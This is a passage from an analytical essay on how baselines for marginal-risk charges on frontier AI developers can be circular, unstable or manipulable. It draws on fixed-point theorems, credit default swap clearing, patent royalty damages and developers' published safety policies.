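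### Rules that no outcome satisfies

In the release game, both developers faced the same kind of charge. Suppose instead that A operates under a shared risk budget with room for only one release. A still earns 4 from releasing, but pays a penalty of 10 if B releases too. A therefore wants to release only if B does not. B still faces the counterfactual charge, so it wants to release only if A does, because then it adds no harm. There are four possible outcomes, and in each of them somebody wants to change:

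| Outcome | Who wants to change, and why |
|---|---|
| Neither releases | A, because the budget has room |
| Only A releases | B, because a second release adds no harm |
| Both release | A, because together they exceed the budget |
| Only B releases | B, because it now answers for all the harm |

If the developers could withdraw their models as easily as release them, they would cycle through the rows of this table indefinitely. The assessor can calculate every payment in the table, but no outcome would be stable under those payments. Each rule makes sense by itself, and an industry could easily end up with both, since the AI Futures Project has suggested limits on each company's risk while several safety policies already refer to marginal risk.

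Tarski's theorem does not apply here because A takes less risk when its rival takes more, while B takes more risk when its rival does. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from 1911, allows such opposite responses but requires them to be continuous. If each developer's conduct lies in a limited range, and a small change in its rivals' conduct never causes a sudden jump in its own, then F has at least one fixed point.

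When conduct is a single number x between 0 and 100, a fixed point is where the graph of F(x) meets the diagonal line y = x. At the left edge, the graph cannot be below the diagonal, because conduct cannot be less than 0. At the right edge, it cannot be above the diagonal, because conduct cannot exceed 100. An unbroken curve between the two edges must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, but a curve with a jump can cross it without touching it. The limited range also matters, because a developer that always adds 1 to its present level of risk never settles unless it reaches a maximum.

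A regulator who wants to guarantee that consistent baselines exist should therefore phase in charges and duties gradually rather than impose them in full at a threshold. Brouwer's theorem does not show how to find a solution, and there may be more than one.

Releases are yes-or-no decisions, but the probability of releasing can vary gradually. A's expected payoff from releasing is 4 minus 10 times the probability that B releases, so it is zero when that probability is 0.4. B's expected payoff from releasing is zero when A releases with probability 0.6. If A releases with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, neither can do better by changing, so the circle has a solution once probabilities are allowed.

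Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. His proof uses a rule that takes everyone's current probabilities and raises the probability of any option that would do better than the player's current mixture. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some set of probabilities unchanged. With those probabilities, no player has a better option.

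The probabilities more plausibly describe how unsure each company is about the other than a company choosing at random whether to release. But this solution is of little use to a regulator. There is a 24% chance that both companies release and exceed the budget, and a 76% chance that at least one releases and the harm occurs. If B releases, it expects to pay 10 × 0.4, or 4, which is exactly what it earns, so the charge no longer discourages B from releasing.

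Nash also proved that a game with identical players has an equilibrium in which they all behave alike. That equilibrium may not be a good one, even if it would suit a regulator who wants to treat developers equally. In another of Regan's button cases, the world is worth 4 if exactly one agent pushes, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. The best outcomes require two identical agents to act differently. If both must push with the same probability, the equilibrium is for each to push 80% of the time, which is worth only 3.2 on average.

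Finance has a more concrete example of a circle with no solution. A credit default swap is a contract in which one party pays another if a third company fails to pay its debts. After a crisis, somebody has to work out which banks are bankrupt and what share of its debts each can pay. Each bank's share depends on what it receives from the other banks, which depends in turn on the shares they can pay. *Default Ambiguity* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2020) treats the shares as a fixed point of an updating rule and shows that swaps can leave the rule with no fixed point.

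In their simplest example, Bank A has no assets of its own and owes 1 to an outside creditor. Bank B owes 2 to A, and B's only asset is a swap that pays it 6 times the share of A's debts that A leaves unpaid. A bankrupt bank loses half of what it receives before it can pay its creditors.

If A can pay in full, the swap pays nothing, so B has no money to pay A, and A cannot pay its creditor. If A is bankrupt, it pays at most half of its debts, so the swap pays B at least 3. B then pays A the full 2, and A can easily pay its creditor. Both assumptions therefore lead to contradictions. A has in effect bought insurance against its own bankruptcy through B, possibly without either bank noticing.

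The contradiction depends on the cost of bankruptcy. If bankrupt banks lose nothing, A can pay six-sevenths of its debt. The swap then pays B 6 × 1/7, or six-sevenths, which B passes to A and A passes to the creditor. Schuldenzucker and colleagues prove that a solution always exists when bankruptcy costs nothing, and that with any cost at all, some networks have no solution. The cost creates a jump, because a bank that is one cent short suddenly loses a large part of its money. A duty that suddenly applies when an AI developer passes a threshold creates the same kind of jump.

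They also find networks with conflicting solutions. If two banks each hold insurance against the other's failure, either can survive on the payout if the other goes bankrupt, but they cannot both do well. An authority would have to choose whose shareholders to favour, and both banks would lobby. Two AI developers, A and B, would be in this position if they shared a budget with room for only one release. Release by A alone and release by B alone would both be consistent solutions, and each company would want to be the one that releases.

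To find out when this problem arises, Schuldenzucker and colleagues draw a link wherever one bank's health affects another's. A link is "long" if the two banks do well or badly together, and "short" if one gains when the other does badly. If the links form no loops, there is exactly one solution. If there are loops but none contains a short link, there is at least one solution.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers. A developer that relaxes when its rivals relax has a long link to them, and one that uses whatever room they leave in a budget has a short link. Developers that only imitate each other always have a consistent outcome, though it may be a very risky one. A solution can fail to exist only when a loop includes a developer that does the opposite of its rivals. Even then there may be a solution, as there is for the two developers who share a budget.

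Central administration does not necessarily help. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have made banks route many of these contracts through a well-funded central body. Schuldenzucker and colleagues construct a network that still has no solution under this arrangement, because each bank's finances still depend on whether another bank fails. For the same reason, an agency that only collected counterfactual charges from AI developers would not remove the circular dependence between them.

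In large networks, even finding out whether a solution exists can be impractical. *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2017) proves that this problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long in the worst cases. *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps* (Čertík, 2026) shows that finding an approximate solution remains hard even if the share each bank can pay may be wrong by 25 percentage points, and gives a fast method that works once the permitted error exceeds about 28 points. For AI developers, computation is probably the smallest problem. Ten developers who each make one yes-or-no decision have only 1,024 possible outcomes, which a computer can check almost instantly. It is harder to learn the developers' rules and to decide what to do if the check finds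 several solutions or none.

### "Meet or exceed" against "more protective"

The same tests apply to the wording in developers' safety policies. Suppose every developer adopted a given clause and all the clauses applied at once, which is not the case today. Higher x still means more risk.

Two developers, A and B, might each promise to meet or exceed the other's safety, as Anthropic has promised to do if all its advanced competitors are careful. A's promise requires x_A ≤ x_B, and B's requires x_B ≤ x_A. Both promises hold at any common level, whether the developers are both at 5 units of risk or both at 95. The promises therefore prevent either developer from being less safe than the other, but they don't prevent both from being reckless. Anthropic's actual commitment avoids the common level of 95 because it applies only to competitors that can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic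 risk.

Now suppose each developer must be strictly more protective than the other, the wording OpenAI uses when it lowers its own requirements because of a rival. Then x_A must be below x_B and x_B below x_A, which is impossible. Specifying a margin does not help, because if each must stay 10% below the other, the only fixed point is zero risk for both, where neither is more protective.

A single strict clause is enough to cause the contradiction. If A promises to be at least as safe as B, and B promises to be safer than A, no pair of safety levels keeps both promises. Trying to keep them would at least push both companies to keep tightening their safeguards, as each tried to get ahead of the other. But OpenAI's clause only permits a company to relax its safeguards under a condition, so a company can always comply by not relaxing them. In practice, the contradiction would mean that two companies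 could not both use the permission by citing each other's current safeguards.

They could do so by taking turns. OpenAI's clause concerns a system that another developer has already released, so the comparison is not circular. Suppose that two careful companies, A and B, both start at 10 units of risk and a careless third company releases a model at 90. A cites that release and relaxes to 80, which is more protective than 90. B then cites A's release and relaxes to 79. Each company is stricter than the one it cited, and their claims are consistent, but A and B now create about eight times as much risk as before.

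With dated comparisons, the result depends on who moves first. Credit default swaps have a similar problem. If an authority settles the contracts between the two banks above one at a time, it always gets an answer, but the answer depends on the order. Settling A's debt to the outside creditor first leaves A with 2 and B with 4, while settling B's debt to A first leaves A with nothing and B with 6. Schuldenzucker and colleagues warn that any such order is somewhat arbitrary and open to strategic manipulation. An AI company that wanted looser standards would have a similar reason to wait for a careless rival to release first.

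### When the world without a developer has no answer

So far, a solution has meant a consistent state of the industry as it is. A counterfactual charge also requires a consistent state of the industry with one developer missing, and one of these states can exist without the other.

The general theory comes from work on causal models, which describe each quantity in a system by an equation that may involve other quantities and chance. To find what would happen if something were different, an analyst replaces one of the equations with a fixed value, which statisticians call an intervention, and solves the rest again. If no quantity affects itself through a loop, there is always exactly one solution, both before and after the intervention. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that when there are loops, the equations may have no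 solution or several, and an intervention can destroy a solution or create one where there was none.

"Without this developer" is an intervention that replaces the developer's rule with "never releases". In the pair with no stable outcome, A releases only if B does not, and B releases only if A does. If A is removed, B does not release either. The harm without A is therefore zero, even though the harm with A has no settled value.

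Removing a developer can also leave several possible baselines. Suppose that A's departure leaves two rivals who each set their conduct at 1.5 times the other's, minus 10. Their combined risk could be 0, 40 or 200 units, and A's charge would depend on which the assessor chose as the baseline.

The most awkward case for a regulator is a stable industry in which one company's baseline has no stable outcome. This happens when company C, which always releases, joins A and B, the pair with no stable outcome. C uses up the only place in the budget, so A holds back. B compares itself only with A, so it holds back too. Only C releases, the harm is 10, and no company wants to change its decision. To calculate C's charge, the regulator has to subtract the harm that A and B would do without C. But without C, A and B keep changing their decisions, with no harm when neither releases and harm of 10 the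 rest of the time. If the regulator lets them randomise, as in Nash's theorem, the average harm is 7.6 and C owes 2.4. Otherwise, the harm without C has no settled value, so C's charge is undefined.

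## Charges that change the baseline they are computed from

A charge can change the baseline it is computed from, even when the industry would settle at a single level of risk. The baseline is rivals' conduct, and the charge makes those rivals take less risk. If a regulator measures the baseline before the charge begins, that measurement may be out of date by the time the first bills go out.

### The whole bill and the cost of one more unit

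Suppose each of two developers gains 20x − x²/2 from conduct x, in the same units as the charge (the numbers are again invented). An extra unit of risk is then worth 20 − x to the developer. This falls to zero at x = 20, so each developer chooses 20 when there is no charge. At a charge rate t of 5, each chooses 15, because an extra unit is worth 5 at that point.

The charge is 5(x − β), or 5x − 5β. If the developer can't influence β, the 5β term is the same whether it chooses 14, 15 or 16, so its best choice is 15 for every baseline. Its bill still depends heavily on the baseline.

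| Baseline | Charge at conduct of 15 | Gain left after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 112.5 |
| 15, the rival's conduct under the charge | 0 | 187.5 |
| 20, the rival's conduct before the charge | −25 | 212.5 |

A baseline of 20 describes a world without the charge, not a world without the developer. A government that uses it pays both companies for an improvement that the charge caused. With two developers, the government collects 150, collects nothing or pays out 50, depending on the baseline, but total risk is 30 units in every case. The baseline changes who pays, but as long as developers can't move it, it doesn't change the marginal incentive, which is the cost of taking a little more risk.

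Pollution policy relies on the same fact. In a cap-and-trade system, the government limits total emissions and firms trade permits to emit. A firm that received its permits free still gives up the sale price whenever it uses one, so it has the same reason to cut emissions as a firm that bought them. Hahn and Stavins, in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property and find support for it in some real systems but not all. Pezzey (2006) proposes a similar design for taxes, in which firms pay only on emissions above a threshold that corresponds to β, because neither a full tax nor free permits can be both efficient and politically acceptable.

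A developer's decision to enter the market, unlike its conduct, depends on its total charge. Suppose running a frontier laboratory costs 150 a year, whatever its conduct. With a baseline of 0, a developer has 112.5 to cover that cost, so it stays out. With a baseline of 15, it has 187.5 and enters. Staying out is better for society if the developer's 15 units add to everyone else's and each does harm of 5, because the running cost and the harm then total 225, more than the 187.5 gained. But if rivals would have created the same 15 units in its absence, the harm is no reason to keep it out. The regulator therefore needs the right baseline to get entry decisions right, even though almost any baseline will do for conduct.

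A baseline of 20 can even attract a company that would stay out if there were no charge. Suppose its fixed costs are 205. In an unregulated market it can gain at most 200 before fixed costs, so it would lose 5. Under the charge it gains 187.5 and receives 25 from the government, which leaves a profit of 7.5. The same problem affects a yes-or-no decision about release, because the developer compares its earnings with the entire charge.

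Collinge and Oates (1982) found a related problem in pollution taxes. Taxing every unit of pollution at the harm done by the last unit gives firms the right incentive at the margin, but the total tax is wrong if some units do more harm than others. When each further unit does less harm than the one before, the total is too small, and firms that cost society more than their output is worth may enter or stay. A developer whose first dangerous model did most of the damage would be undercharged if it paid the last model's rate for every model.

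Limits on each firm have their own problem when new firms can enter. Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, shows that a tax on emissions is efficient when small firms can enter and leave freely, while a uniform standard for every firm leads to too many firms and too much pollution. Frontier AI developers are not small, but if the AI Futures Project's illustrative limit stayed at 1% a month for each company, a fourth company would still add another 1% to the total allowed.

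Making the baseline a property right is one way to keep it from distorting entry. Pezzey (2003), in *Emission Taxes and Tradeable Permits: A Comparison of Views on Long-Run Efficiency*, traces a disagreement among economists to whether a tax threshold is a subsidy for firms that produce or a right that firms hold whether or not they produce. In the example, a baseline of 20 is worth a credit of 100. A developer that kept this credit after closing down would have no reason to stay open to collect it. But the government would then be paying companies not to build AI, and it would have to decide which of the many companies not building AI deserved the payment.

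### When a developer can move its own baseline

The independence property can fail if firms influence their own allocation. A HuffPost article by one of the study's authors gives the example of free permits that the government updates according to each firm's output. A firm that produces more then receives more permits, which offset part of the cost of its extra pollution.

A developer gets a similar refund if its rivals follow it and their conduct is its baseline. With a response slope of s, the baseline is some fixed amount k plus s·x, and the charge becomes:

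t · (x − k − s·x) = t(1 − s) · x − t·k

Each extra unit now costs the developer t(1 − s), its effective rate. With t at 5 and s at 0.6, the effective rate falls from 5 to 2 and the developer's conduct rises from 15 to 18.

| Response slope | Effective rate | Developer's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 7 | 13 |
| 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 18 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 1.2 | −1 | 21 |

If rivals copy the developer exactly, the charge has no effect. If they respond more than one for one, the charge rewards the developer for taking more risk than it would without one. If the slope is negative, rivals become safer as the developer becomes riskier, so the effective rate is higher than 5.

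This matters only if a developer foresees its rivals' response. If it takes their conduct as given, it still chooses 15, even if they do follow. The rivals also need a reason to follow. In the simple example they have none, because each developer's best choice is 15 whatever the other does. Competition for customers could give them a reason, and so could a safety policy that permits weaker safeguards once a rival has weakened its own.

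The discount is hard to defend as a measure of responsibility. At a slope of 0.6, a developer that adds one unit of risk raises total risk by 1.6 units. Whether it should answer for the other 0.6 is debatable, especially if its rivals already pay for their own conduct. But it's odd for a developer to pay less per unit because other companies imitate it, since companies with more influence over the industry's standards then pay less to lower them.

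A regulator could try to cancel the discount by raising the charge rate, t. At a slope of 0.6, setting t to 12.5 restores an effective rate of 5. This works only if the estimate of the slope is accurate. If the true slope is 0.8, the effective rate is 2.5 and conduct is 17.5. If it's 0.2, the effective rate is 10 and conduct falls to 10. Developers with different amounts of influence would also need different charge rates.

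### Self-confirming and self-defeating charges

The baseline may also depend on the charge rate. Let ρ be the replacement rate, the share of a developer's risk that rivals would create in its place if it withdrew. If ρ is 0.9, 90 of every 100 units of risk would exist anyway. The developer pays for only the other 10, which turns a charge rate of 5 into an effective rate of 0.5. A high s reduces the rate by the same arithmetic, but it means that rivals copy the developer, not that they would replace it.

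Whether rivals would fill a gap may depend on what the charge does to their own costs and opportunities. Write τ for the effective rate and ρ(τ) for the replacement rate when developers face it. An accurate charge must then satisfy:

τ = 5 · (1 − ρ(τ))

Suppose first that ρ is 0.9 when τ is below 3, and 0.2 when τ is 3 or more. This could happen if rivals pay the same charge, because they would willingly take over a departing developer's business and its risk at a low rate but hold back at a high one. Now suppose ρ is 0.2 when τ is below 3, and 0.9 when τ is 3 or more. This could happen if the main rivals are outside the charge, perhaps in another country. A low rate gives them little advantage, but a high rate gives them enough to justify building the capacity to replace the companies that pay.

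| Rate the regulator starts with | Rate it then calculates if charged rivals hold back | Rate it then calculates if uncharged rivals fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

If rivals hold back when they are charged, either rate leads to the finding that justifies it. At a rate of 0.5, developers choose 19.5, and the regulator correctly finds that rivals would replace 90% of any developer's risk. At a rate of 4, developers choose 16, and the regulator correctly finds that rivals would replace only 20%.

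An economist who studied this industry before the charge existed would find the 90% figure and recommend a rate of 0.5. A year later the figure would still be 90%, so the recommendation would look right, and the data would not show that a rate of 4 would have been equally accurate. This weakens the argument that a developer's rivals would carry on regardless, because that may be true only because nobody charges the rivals either. A regulator who wanted the safer outcome would have to start at 3 or more, even though the evidence available at the time supported 0.5.

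When uncharged rivals fill the gap, no rate stays accurate once it is imposed. A rate of 4 brings in replacements who make 0.5 the accurate figure, and a rate of 0.5 removes their advantage and makes 4 accurate again. This happens partly because the replacement share, ρ, jumps at a rate of 3. If ρ instead rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.9 as the rate rose from 0 to 5, a rate of about 2.35 would stay accurate. But that rate would still be lower than the 4 that the regulator could justify if replacement stayed at 20%. Charging the rivals too would do more good than a better formula, because it would remove the advantage that makes them ready to step in.

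### The same circle in patent damages

A similar circularity arises in American patent cases. When a company uses a patented invention without permission, the owner can claim a "reasonable royalty", which usually means the fee the two would have agreed on beforehand. Because they never made that agreement, courts often look at what other companies paid to license the same patent. *How Patent Damages Skew Licensing Markets* (Hovenkamp and Masur, 2017) dates this practice to at least the late nineteenth century.

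Nobody would pay for a licence if the owner couldn't sue, so the price of a licence reflects the damages that the buyer expects a court to award. Masur (2014), in *Can Existing Licenses be Used to Estimate Reasonable Royalty Damages?*, gives an example. A patent owner and a first company agree that a licence would be worth $20 million if the patent were certainly valid and the company certainly infringed it. They think there is a 25% chance that a court would find both, so they settle on $5 million. The owner then sues a second company and wins, but a court that copies the earlier licence awards only $5 million. A third company, with a 50% chance of losing in court, will now pay about $2.5 million for a licence. It would have paid $10 million if it expected a court to award the full $20 million.

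If courts set awards by simply copying licence fees, and every buyer had a 50% chance of losing in court, each award would be half the one before. Awards would fall toward zero, however good the invention. In a 2016 Jotwell review of Masur's later article, the law professor Ted Sichelman compares this to a world where the only penalty for stealing a bicycle is paying its market price. Theft would push the price down, which would lower the penalty and encourage more theft. The cost of making a bicycle would eventually stop the fall, but another copy of a patented product often costs very little to make.

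The circle can also push awards up. *Breaking the Vicious Cycle of Patent Damages* (Lee and Melamed, 2016) starts with a company that learns of a patent only after launching its product. Redesigning the product would be expensive, so the patent owner can demand more than the invention is worth. Courts that count those switching costs award too much, later licence fees rise to match, and the higher fees become evidence in the next case. A jury awarded about $33.5 million against Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, and the court ordered it to stop infringing. The company then settled for $612.5 million.

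*Reasonable Royalties*, by Cotter and colleagues, treats these as separate circularities, one that inflates awards and one that deflates them. The two might cancel out, but nobody can measure either well enough to know. Masur thinks they would cancel out only by "pure fortuity".

People also change their behaviour when they know a court may use it as a benchmark. Lee and Melamed point out that patent owners have a reason to license first to the companies least able to resist a high price. Hovenkamp and Masur describe owners who refuse to sell cheap licences to minor competitors, because a major rival could later cite the price. Other owners bundle a licence with unwanted extras to make it harder to compare, or keep it confidential. AI developers would have similar reasons to hide or relabel their conduct if it affected what they or their rivals paid.

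EcoFactor, which owns a patent on smart thermostats, sued Google and won about $20 million after its expert told the jury that three earlier licensees had agreed to a particular rate per thermostat. Two of those licences mentioned the rate only as what EcoFactor believed was reasonable. Under one of the two, the payment was not a royalty and did not depend on sales, and under the other, the licensee had not agreed that the rate was reasonable. In *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025), the full Federal Circuit ordered a new trial on damages. It still called actual licences "highly probative", so the circularity remains, but courts now have a clear precedent for rejecting a benchmark that one party wrote for itself.

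### Proposed remedies and the replies to them

Courts could multiply old licence fees to undo the discount for uncertainty, but Cotter and colleagues explain that using the same multiplier for every patent makes the awards circular again. If the average owner has a 25% chance of winning, the multiplier would be four. An owner with a 90% chance already sells licences at nearly full value, so multiplying by four makes the next award 3.6 times what it should be. Buyers expect the inflated award and pay more for licences, which makes the following award larger still. For patents weaker than average, awards keep shrinking instead. Tailoring the multiplier to each licence would avoid this, but the court would need to know what odds the parties had assumed, which they may never have written down. A regulator who raised every AI developer's charge rate to 12.5 because the average response slope was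 0.6 would make the same mistake.

Courts could instead rely on licences that the parties negotiated when the patent owner was almost certain to win, such as settlements late in a trial that the owner was winning. Few cases offer such evidence, and a buyer facing a court order to stop selling its product may have overpaid. Lee and Melamed would value the patent by how much better it was than the next-best alternative before the infringement, leaving out the later cost of switching.

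Masur (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Patent Licenses*, concludes that none of the reforms he examines is close to a complete answer and that courts may have to largely ignore existing licences. He and Hovenkamp later proposed basing damages on the technology's value to the infringer. That would remove the circularity, but Sichelman replies that such values are notoriously hard to estimate. Sichelman would rather reward patent owners according to their research spending and the risk of failure they took.

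Others think the critics have gone too far. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Different Views on Comparable Licenses in Recent Patent Remedies Scholarship* (2015) discusses Masur's article alongside the work of economist J. Gregory Sidak, who agrees with an appeals court that comparable licences are accurate and reliable evidence. Sidak would estimate the least the owner would accept and the most the user would pay, then divide the difference according to their bargaining power. This makes the result depend more on the invention's value, although the evidence of bargaining power may itself come from old licences. Cotter and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider presuming an even split unless someone produces better evidence.

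They also suggest that the problem may be "more theoretical than practical", because median damages in the United States showed no consistent rise or fall over about a decade. That is decent evidence against a runaway spiral, but much weaker evidence that awards are right. Suppose that an invention is worth $20 million, the owner always has a 50% chance of winning, and courts give equal weight to the last licence and to an accurate independent estimate. Awards fall from $20 million to $15 million, then to $13.75 million, and level off at about $13.3 million, which is a third too low. An AI charge whose baseline had stopped moving could be wrong in the same way.

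### Before, afterwards or a step at a time

How much a developer can influence its baseline depends on when the regulator sets it. If the regulator announces the baseline before the year begins and doesn't change it, nothing the developer does that year can affect it, so an extra unit of risk costs the full 5. But the announced figure may turn out to be badly wrong. In 2012, for example, a jury decided that DuPont owed Monsanto $1 billion for infringing a patent on seeds, based on what the companies would have agreed in advance, even though DuPont never sold any of the seed.

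A regulator who waits until the end of the year can use better information, including what rivals actually did. But developers who expect this will take their influence over rivals into account, so the effective rate falls to t(1 − s).

The patent literature contains a possible compromise. German courts ask what the parties would have agreed to beforehand if they had known everything that happened later. Cotter and colleagues recommend a version of this for American courts, in which the imaginary bargain takes place before the user makes investments it can't recover. Lee and Melamed object that real negotiators would already have allowed for a range of outcomes, and that later evidence tends to bring in switching costs. Cotter and colleagues reply that hindsight matters only when the parties' expectations were wrong, and that courts can exclude switching costs directly.

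For an AI charge, this would mean publishing the formula in advance and filling in some of the numbers later. If outside researchers discovered that an attack was much easier than anyone had thought, the regulator could revise the baseline, because no developer had caused the change. The regulator would not revise it for changes in rivals' conduct that the developer might have caused. Telling these two kinds of change apart would sometimes be difficult, but it's a narrower problem than re-estimating the whole baseline.

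The remaining option is to update the baseline every year, using last year's conduct as this year's baseline. In the first example, both developers start at 20, their level without the charge, so each receives 25 in the first year. From the second year on, the baseline is 15 and nobody pays anything. The delay does little to stop developers from moving their own baselines. If rivals follow with a slope of 0.6 and the developer values next year's money at 90% of this year's, the effective rate is 5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6), or 2.3, only slightly higher than the 2 it would face if the baseline moved at once.

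With self-confirming rates, repeated adjustment leads to whichever of them is on the same side of 3 as the starting rate. With self-defeating rates, adjustment never settles, and the regulator's rate alternates between 0.5 and 4 while the developers' conduct alternates between 19.5 and 16. Moving only a tenth of the way towards the newly calculated rate each year would shrink these swings. The rate would eventually stay between about 2.75 and 3.1, with conduct close to 17. Companies could plan around a charge that steady, although it would never match the replacement rate that the regulator measured.

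## Baselines fixed in advance: past dates, earlier releases and forecasts

The simplest way to break the circle is to measure developers against something that none of them can now change. If the baseline β is a constant, neither A's nor B's conduct affects the other's baseline. The charge cannot shift the baseline either, because it affects only what developers do after it begins. In the running example with a charge rate of 5, each developer still chooses 15 units of risk and owes 5(15 − β).

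Someone still has to choose the constant. It could be based on the state of the world on a past date, the models already on the market when a new one is released, or a forecast published before the charge begins.

### A frozen date

A frozen baseline is tied to a past date. OpenAI uses one to decide whether a model needs its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known weapons, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI also gives 2021 as an example in its test for which dangers to track, which asks whether an outcome is "net new" or already achievable without frontier AI. The date for weapons was still 2021 when OpenAI published its separate governance framework in May 2026.

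Anthropic's baseline is less definite. Its threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model to do what would "otherwise" require one of a few world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Anthropic gives no baseline date for known weapons.

*California SB 53* (2025), a law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, uses a baseline with no date. It defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model could help people do. The definition excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, so a rival's chatbot does not count as an alternative source.

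| Policy | What it covers | What it compares a model with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help for novices with known biological or chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | AI that speeds up AI research | Its own researchers, or the pace of progress, in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Novel biological or chemical weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| California | Information that a model provides | Public sources other than foundation models, at any date |

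Moving the baseline date by two years can change the result a lot. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a 2023 baseline includes it but a 2021 baseline does not. A new model that helped a novice exactly as much as GPT-4 did would add nothing over the 2023 baseline and possibly quite a lot over the 2021 one.

The Californian baseline can still change as search engines improve and scientists publish. That seems right, because a developer shouldn't be held responsible for information that anyone can now find in a library. But the law does not specify whether an ordinary website where somebody has posted a chatbot's answer counts as a source other than a foundation model. If it does, one company's careless release could gradually reduce the risk that the law attributes to another company's model. The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not apply when a model carries out a cyberattack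 itself.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. OpenAI's policy uses both. It decides whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with a fixed 2021 baseline, which rivals' models can't affect, but it does consider those models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

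### What a frozen date costs

Measuring harm from a frozen date counts overlapping harms more than once. In the release game, the two models together cause harm of 10, but compared with a world that has neither, each causes the full 10. At a charge rate of 1, the two developers together owe 20 for harm of 10, and five developers with equivalent models would owe 50.

This does no damage in the original game, where a release earns 4 and shouldn't happen anyway. Suppose instead that A's release earns 12, which makes it worth having despite the harm, and B's earns 7. Once A has released, B's release would add 7 in earnings and no harm, but the frozen baseline means B would be charged 10, so it holds back. When harms don't overlap, as when two chatbots each give bad medical advice to their own users, the charges add up correctly and the problem doesn't arise.

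The regulator also has to look at one developer at a time. Suppose it fixes the baseline at 2021 but lets the whole industry's risk rise by only 1 unit above that level, and A and B each have a model that would add 1. Whichever company releases first uses the whole allowance. This is the shared budget with space for one release. Either A releases or B does, both outcomes are consistent, and fixing the date doesn't determine which one occurs.

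Estimating what people could have done in a past year is a separate task. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk of an attack without large language models. The estimate starts from the frequency of similar attacks, historical case studies and incident reports, and at least one specialist reviews each scenario in full. This is feasible for crimes with a long history. It will probably get harder as the baseline date gets further away, because there will be fewer recent attacks in which nobody used AI. Loss of control has no equivalent baseline, so there is no earlier risk to subtract.

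The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, raises a different objection in a 2025 report on risk thresholds. It grants that a static standard is consistent and clear, but objects that such a standard could "handicap" a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that it does not account for changes unrelated to AI. For example, if laboratory equipment became much cheaper after 2021, a comparison with 2021 would attribute the resulting increase in danger to whichever model came next.

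The handicap is a serious problem for a voluntary policy but a much smaller one for a charge that every regulated developer pays, because a careless rival would be measured against the same year and would owe more. Competition from developers outside the regulator's reach would remain, and changing the baseline would not extend that reach.

### Comparing each model with those already out

A rolling baseline includes every model released before the one being assessed. It isn't circular, because each model is compared only with earlier ones. The first model's baseline contains no other model, the second's contains only the first, and so on, so an assessor can work through the releases in order without having to solve for two together.

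In the earlier example of three developers racing to build a dangerous system, adding them one at a time raised total risk by 72, 14.4 and 2.88 points. Charging each developer for its own increase has the advantage that the charges add up to exactly the total. However, the first developer pays 25 times as much as the third for identical conduct, so every developer would prefer to go last. That might slow a race down, but if a company not subject to the charge went first, the rest could follow and pay much less.

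Most safety policies allow small increases in danger without penalty, so the danger can drift upward. Suppose a regulator passes any model that is at most 1 unit more dangerous than the most dangerous one on the market. Ten developers in turn release models that are each 1 unit more dangerous than the last. All ten pass, and the tenth is 10 units more dangerous than anything available at the start. If the baseline were fixed at the start, with the same tolerance, the second model would fail because it is 2 units above the baseline.

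The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and says that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everybody. It suggests that developers could commit to standards as stringent as the industry's current level and share enough information for others to check. That would stop any one company from falling behind the rest, but they could all lower their standards together and still keep a promise to match one another.

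Drift gets faster if the tolerance is a percentage. At 10% per release, risk more than doubles within eight releases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for measuring increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. Under an absolute tolerance, risk still grows, but steadily instead of compounding.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk could grow exponentially if existing models are the baseline. Its main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so a mistake need not stay in the baseline, but nobody can withdraw a model that others have downloaded. The paper accepts that comparison with other available models can be useful, provided it isn't the only comparison, but rejects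 outright approving each open release by reference to the previous one.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) instead proposes a moving baseline, matching the scrutiny of an open model to its distance from the best closed models. One that exceeded them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. This saves effort, but a model can move from one group to the other without changing. If the best closed models score 50 on some scale of dangerous capability, an open model scoring 60 would get the most intensive testing. If the best closed models score 120 a year later, a new open model scoring 60 would get the simplified evaluation, though it could help an attacker just as much. The framework acknowledges that comparison at release does not establish how much harm an open model could do later.

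Williams and colleagues also list a developer's own previous model as a possible baseline. This would be a bad choice for a charge, because an extra unit of risk would cost the developer 5 this year but, by raising its baseline, save it 5 next year. If the developer values next year's money at 90% of this year's, the saving is worth 4.5 and the effective rate is only 0.5.

### Medical devices and French trains

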